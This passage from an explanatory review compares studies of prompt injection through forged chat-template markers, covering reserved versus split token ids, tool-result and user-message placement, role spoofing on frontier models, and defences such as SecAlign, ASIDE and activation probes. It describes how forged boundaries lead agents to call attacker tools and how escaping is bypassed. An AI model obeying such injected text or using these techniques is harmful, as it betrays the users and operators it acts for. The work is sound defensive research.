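Qwen3-8B also writes out its reasoning before it acts, which helped the attacker when markers were split. With reasoning switched off, the attack success rate fell from 75.3% to 35.8% for split markers but rose slightly for reserved ids, widening the identity gap from 8.1 to 49.8 points. This is probably because a reserved token directly marks the start of a new message, whereas with ordinary tokens the model has to infer it from the text.

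The size of the gap also depended on the exact forged text. Qwen3-8B's gap disappeared with one other arrangement of the same markers and grew to 18.8 points with another. Llama 3.1's gap stayed between 55 and 62 points under the same changes.

#### Where the effect comes from

Models seem to learn this response to reserved tokens during chat training. Zhan's team compared the base versions of three models, which have only learned to continue text, with the versions trained to follow instructions. They subtracted the logit (the raw score a model gives to a possible next token) for the user's tool from the logit for the attacker's tool.

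Compared with split markers, reserved markers shifted this difference 0.68 towards the attacker in the trained version of Qwen3-8B, but 0.46 away from the attacker in the base version. Training changed the markers' effect in the same direction in the other two models. Zhan and colleagues suggest that reserved markers appear only at genuine boundaries during this training, so the model learns to predict new instructions after them.

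The attack often succeeds without the marker's own id. A model converts each id to a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. When the team gave Llama 3.1 the vector of a different reserved token at each marker, the attack still succeeded in 96.1% of cases. It succeeded in only 58.4% when they used the average of the vectors for the ordinary tokens that spell out the marker.

#### Complete tasks and tool markers

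The gap was smaller on AgentDojo, at 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B over 409 pairs of user and attacker tasks. In a second set of AgentDojo tests, it ranged from 3.5 to 25.5 points, depending on the model and the kind of task. Attacks in that second set succeeded in at most 41.3% of cases even with reserved ids, so the rate had less room to fall. Splitting the markers reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama 3.1 in banking tasks from 22.5% to 6.7%.

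The team also tested forged text built only from the tool markers that `split_special_tokens` often misses. The text closed the tool result and opened a false second one. On the four models that have such tokens, the attack succeeded 9.4 to 19.9 points more often when the markers were encoded as reserved ids, so developers who rely on `split_special_tokens` leave a real weakness open. This weakness is smaller than that from a forged system message, which succeeded 18 to 51 points more often on the same models.

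Zhan and colleagues also found that an attacker who adapts to the encoding can regain most of the lost success, so these gaps measure protection only against the standard attack.

### Why an earlier test found no effect

*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically searches for effective forged templates without access to the target model's internals. The researchers reported an average success rate of 79.76% on AgentDojo across seven closed models. They also found more than 70 vulnerabilities in commercial products, which the vendors confirmed.

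Deng and colleagues also tried splitting markers on Qwen3-8B. Zhan's team reported that the probability of the model calling the attacker's tool fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Deng's team concluded that the attack depends on text that looks like tags, not on reserved tokens.

Zhan's team repeated this measurement on their own cases and got nearly the same result for Qwen3-8B, a fall from 99.998% to 99.860%. But when they let the model write its reply and counted successful attacks, splitting the markers the same way reduced the success rate by 54 percentage points. On Llama 3.1, even the probability measure fell from 95.5% to 55.7%.

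To reproduce the probability measure, the researchers wrote the beginning of a tool call and checked which tool name the model would add. For Qwen3-8B, the attacker's tool was so far ahead of the alternatives that its probability could hardly fall. The measure also leaves out the model's reasoning and its option to call no tool, which is probably how many of the real attacks failed.

However, the 54 points are too high an estimate of what correct encoding achieves on Qwen3-8B, because Deng's team split each marker into single characters, which a tokenizer wouldn't normally do. When the markers were split into the tokenizer's standard pieces, the model recognised them much more easily, and the gap was the 8.1 points in the table.

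### A smaller effect in user messages

Yang and colleagues tested their nameless tokenization on five models and found a much smaller average effect. Each system message described a simple task, such as deciding whether a text was positive or negative. The user message contained the text, with an instruction at the end to print a certain string instead. They counted an attack as successful if the string appeared in the reply.

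The team tested the instruction alone and after a forged boundary that ended the user's message, added a short assistant reply and began a new user message. They encoded the boundary either as ordinary tokens or as reserved ones. Average success was 62.4% without the boundary, 92.8% with ordinary tokens and 99.9% with reserved tokens. The boundary therefore raised success by 30.4 points even when encoded as ordinary tokens, and using reserved tokens added only another 7.1.

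Nearly all of those 7.1 points come from one model, Ministral 3, where the ids were worth 32.8 points. On each of the other four models, they were worth 2.0 points or less. With a differently worded instruction, the average effect of the ids was slightly negative, at −1.2 points.

The results changed when they added two sentences to the system message to tell the model that the user message was data and that the model should ignore any instruction in it. The table shows attack success for the original instruction under both system messages.

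| Model | Task only: no markers | Task only: ordinary | Task only: reserved | With warning: no markers | With warning: ordinary | With warning: reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.8% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.2% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3.0% | 67.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 65.2% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
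| gpt-oss-20b | 98.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 98.3% |

On Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3, the warning stopped almost every plain injection, but a forged boundary with reserved ids still worked nearly every time. Correct encoding cut the forged boundary's success rate to a half on Llama 3.1 and a quarter on Ministral 3. Averaged over all five models, reserved ids raised the attack success rate by 26.5 percentage points with the warning and by 7.1 points without it.

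Once the system message contains such a warning, reserved ids clearly account for most of a forged turn's effect only on Ministral 3, although Yang's team makes the claim more broadly. On Llama 3.1, the look of the markers and the ids contributed about equally. Gemma 4 resisted almost everything after the warning, and on the other two models the ids made little difference. gpt-oss-20b printed the string almost every time whatever the researchers did, so encoding couldn't protect it.

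The success of forged tool results depended more on the ids, even without a warning. Only two of the five chat templates have a tool role. Across those two, correct encoding reduced success from 33.1% to 7.4%. Almost all of that drop came from Qwen3.8-27B, where success fell from 66.2% to 14.5%, because the attack hardly ever worked on Ministral 3 even without correct encoding.

### One model in both studies

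Both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B, with very different results:

| Test | No markers | Ordinary tokens | Reserved tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues: tool result, direct harm | 51.6% | 39.7% | 98.2% |
| Yang and colleagues: user message, task only | 63.2% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Yang and colleagues: user message, with warning | 3.7% | 50.0% | 98.3% |

Attacks succeeded almost every time in all three tests when their markers were encoded as reserved tokens. Encoding the markers as ordinary tokens stopped most attacks in tool results but, without a warning, almost none in user messages.

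The arrangement of the forged messages doesn't explain this. Zhan's team forged a system message in its main test, while Yang's team forged a user message, but Zhan's team also tried a version much like Yang's, with a false assistant reply followed by a user message. On Llama 3.1, that version succeeded in 100.0% of cases with reserved ids and 45.4% without them. The serving engine is also unlikely to be the cause, because both teams used vLLM, and Zhan's team found nearly the same gap when it ran the model in Transformers.

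This is partly a ceiling effect. In Yang's test without a warning, ordinary-looking markers already raised the success rate to 99.7%, so reserved ids could add at most 0.3 percentage points. The probability measure on Qwen3-8B has a similar problem.

It is less clear why ordinary markers worked so well there, but the main reason may be where the injection was placed. A user message normally contains instructions, so a forged user message inside it needs no more authority than the surrounding text already has. In a tool result, the same forgery works only if the model treats data as an instruction. Yang's warning to treat the user message as data makes that message more like a tool result, and with the warning, the effect of the ids rises from 0.3 to 48.3 points.

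The attackers' goals also differed. Printing a harmless string is a minor request, while Zhan's attacks made the agent call a harmful tool. Neither team tested the same injection in both locations, so nobody has yet separated the effect of the location from the effect of the goal.

For developers, the location of the untrusted text is probably the better guide. Correct encoding should considerably help an agent that reads web pages through tools, since that setup resembles Zhan's test. A summarising service that pastes documents into user messages is closer to Yang's test and should gain little unless its system message also includes instructions for handling the documents.

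### An attack that worked better without reserved ids

Correct encoding made one of Yang's attacks more successful. In this attack, the forged boundary introduced a system message instead of a user message. Removing the reserved ids raised its average success rate without a warning from 46.9% to 68.0%, and its rate on Llama 3.1 from 25.7% to 90.9%.

Yang and colleagues explain that when the marker text is encoded as ordinary tokens, everything stays in the one user message that the model is answering, with the instruction near its end. With reserved ids, the instruction sits in a separate system message, followed by a new, empty user message. The model may respond to the empty message and neglect the instruction.

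This isn't a good reason to leave markers forgeable, because an attacker would choose the forged user message, which worked at least as well on every model. If we compare only the most successful attack on each model, correct encoding lowered the success rate slightly on three models, lowered it from 100.0% to 77.4% on Ministral 3, and left it unchanged on gpt-oss-20b. Filtering the markers out also raised the forged system message's average success rate, to between 59.7% and 64.5% depending on the filter.

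The result shows how much the setting matters. When Zhan's forged system message arrived in a tool result, encoded with reserved ids and followed by a new user message, it succeeded in 98.2% of direct-harm cases on the same Llama model.

### Imitation markers and frontier models

In October 2026, Edelman and colleagues reported that leading closed models accept imitation markers even when the tokenizer encodes them as plain text. They call the attack role spoofing because text injected into a tool result imitates a message from the user.

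Many of AgentDojo's attacker tasks are openly malicious, so a model may refuse them even when the real user asks. To test separately whether a model treats injected text as the user's, the team measured how often it carried out the attacker's task under two conditions, using more than a hundred random pairs of tasks per model. In the control, the user asked for the attacker's task after the model had finished the user's own. In the injection, the request appeared only in a tool result, as part of an imitated conversation. The injection rate divided by the control rate shows how close the injection came to having a real user's authority.

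| Model | Ratio | Request in a tool result | Request from the user (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

For four of the six models, an injected request was almost as effective as a real one. The ratio above 100% for Opus 5 is within the margin of error.

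These tests assume an attacker who can put any characters into a tool result without the software escaping them. By default, AgentDojo returns tool results in YAML, a plain-text data format, and escapes special characters. With these settings, the attack failed on Opus 5 but reached a ratio of 86.6% on GPT-5.4. When the team switched to JSON and escaped line breaks and quotation marks, the ratios were 83.6% for Opus 5 and 82.6% for GPT-5.4. Ordinary escaping therefore doesn't reliably prevent the attack, although the result for Opus 5 depended on the format.

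In a simpler set of tests, the attacker's tasks came from the same pool as the user's, so most of them were things the model would normally do. The injection succeeded at least 98.5% of the time on five models and 72.5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither set of tests included Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic trained to resist injections in tool results.

The study has no condition with real reserved ids in the injected text, so it doesn't measure how much correct encoding helped. Outsiders also can't check how a closed service encodes tool results. But if the providers do encode them correctly, as the team assumes, much of the risk remains. The results probably differ from Zhan's partly because Edelman's team forged a longer piece of conversation, including the model's reply to the original tool result.

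### How models judge who is speaking

Role confusion is a model's tendency to attribute text to the wrong source. The term comes from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell. In one of their examples, a user's message imitated the style of an assistant's private reasoning, and some models treated it as their own reasoning even though it had the user role. The paper proposes that models infer roles from style alone.

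Edelman and colleagues found that models also use structure, meaning the markers and role words around a text. They gave models a conversation, quoted a few words from it, and asked whether the message containing those words was a tool result. To test the effect of content, they joined real messages from different speakers into one, so that parts sounded like a different speaker. To test the effect of structure, they filled the messages with random web text, which gives no clue to the speaker, and added imitation markers.

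Imitation markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 showed the opposite tendency. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they don't reliably rank the models. Still, they help explain why a forgery with both the right markers and the right style works so well: it misleads a model whichever clue the model relies on.

Training doesn't necessarily teach a model to distinguish real markers from imitations. The team illustrated this with a two-layer transformer, which they proved could follow any of three rules: rely on content, rely on every marker, or rely only on reserved markers. A number η between 0 and 1 sets how much an imitation marker counts. If no training conversation contains an imitation, changing η doesn't affect any of the model's outputs on the training data, so the data can't favour the safe value of 0.

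### Training, embeddings and probes

Since encoding leaves the model to interpret the text, the other remedies try to change the model or monitor what happens inside it. Telling the model to be careful isn't enough. Chang and colleagues tested three defences of this kind on Qwen3 and Grok-3: warning the model about injections, putting delimiters around the data, and repeating the user's request. With each defence, forged templates still succeeded more often than plain injections did with no defence.

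#### Training on attacks

StruQ and SecAlign, two methods by Chen and colleagues, train a model to ignore instructions in data. StruQ also filters markers out of the data, which damages text that legitimately contains them. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of replies so that it learns to prefer the one that answers the real request. Zhan and colleagues suggest using their comparison to test whether such training stops the model from giving reserved tokens special authority or only from responding to suspicious wording, but they haven't run this test.

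An experiment by Edelman and colleagues shows why the choice of training examples matters. They trained two versions of Qwen3.5-27B to identify who sent a message, one on misleading content and the other on imitation markers. They then tested both on kinds of injection left out of the training. The table shows how often each version gave the correct answer.

| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on imitation markers |
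|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each version resisted the kind of injection it was trained on but had almost no resistance to the other kind. A model trained only on plain-language injections could therefore do very well on a standard test and still accept a forged boundary. The obvious next step is to train on both kinds, but the team warns that adding more cases doesn't guarantee that the model learns the right rule.

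#### Marking every token

Other methods change the model's input so that the role doesn't depend on markers alone. Segment embeddings add a vector to each token to indicate which part of the conversation it belongs to. ASIDE represents instructions and data differently, starting at the first step of processing. With either method, a forged marker in a tool result would still carry the label for data. But both methods require training the model this way, and the serving software has to supply the right label for each token.

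Yang and colleagues tested three versions of one model that the developers of ASIDE had released: one without such separation, one with segment embeddings and one with ASIDE. In each table cell, the figure before the arrow is for standard tokenization and the figure after it is for nameless tokenization.

| Measure | No separation | Segment embeddings | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 86.1% → 86.1% | 85.1% → 85.5% | 74.7% → 74.7% |
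| Attack: no markers | 7.4% → 7.4% | 15.5% → 15.5% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Attack: misspelled markers | 74.0% → 74.0% | 5.4% → 5.4% | 0.3% → 0.3% |
| Attack: forged user message | 61.1% → 60.8% | 26.0% → 2.0% | 0.0% → 0.3% |
| Attack: forged system message | 98.0% → 66.6% | 20.6% → 63.2% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

ASIDE stopped almost every attack, but its accuracy on ordinary tasks was 11.4 points lower than that of the version without separation. That loss would be too large for many applications. Segment embeddings gave partial protection and lowered accuracy by only about a point.

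Yang's team concludes that nameless tokenization adds nothing after this kind of training. That fits the results for ASIDE but not those for segment embeddings, where correct encoding nearly stopped the forged user message from working but tripled the success of the forged system message. A team that combines nameless tokenization with this kind of training would need to test the combination, because good results for each separately don't show that they work well together.

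#### Reading the role from inside the model

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Edelman and colleagues trained probes to recognise whether the model was treating each token as part of a tool result. The serving software has the true role of every message, so it can compare that role with the probe's output. If the model treats part of a tool result as text from another source, the software can flag the result.

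The probes worked best when the team trained them on conversations made of random tokens, which have no style that a probe could learn to rely on. Ye's team had trained similar probes on single messages to study role confusion but hadn't tested them as detectors.

On Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, the new probes detected more than 99% of the injections and flagged none of the clean test conversations. The test included only a little over 2,000 clean conversations, so a busy service could still see some false alarms. The detection rate covers only injections that had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts, which makes sense for a detector of this kind.

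Asking the model who had written a passage also detected injections, until the injected text included an instruction to answer falsely. With that instruction, the method detected almost none of the injections on Gemma 4 and a quarter of them on Qwen3.5, while the probes still detected them all. The published tests don't include an attacker who optimises the text against the probe, so they don't show how long the probes' advantage would last.

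Probes add little computation and don't require changes to the model, but they detect only role confusion. They may miss an email that persuades an agent to forward a document but doesn't pretend to be from the user. They also need access to the model's activations, so developers who call a closed model depend on the provider to add them. Edelman's team notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes probes that detect injected instructions.
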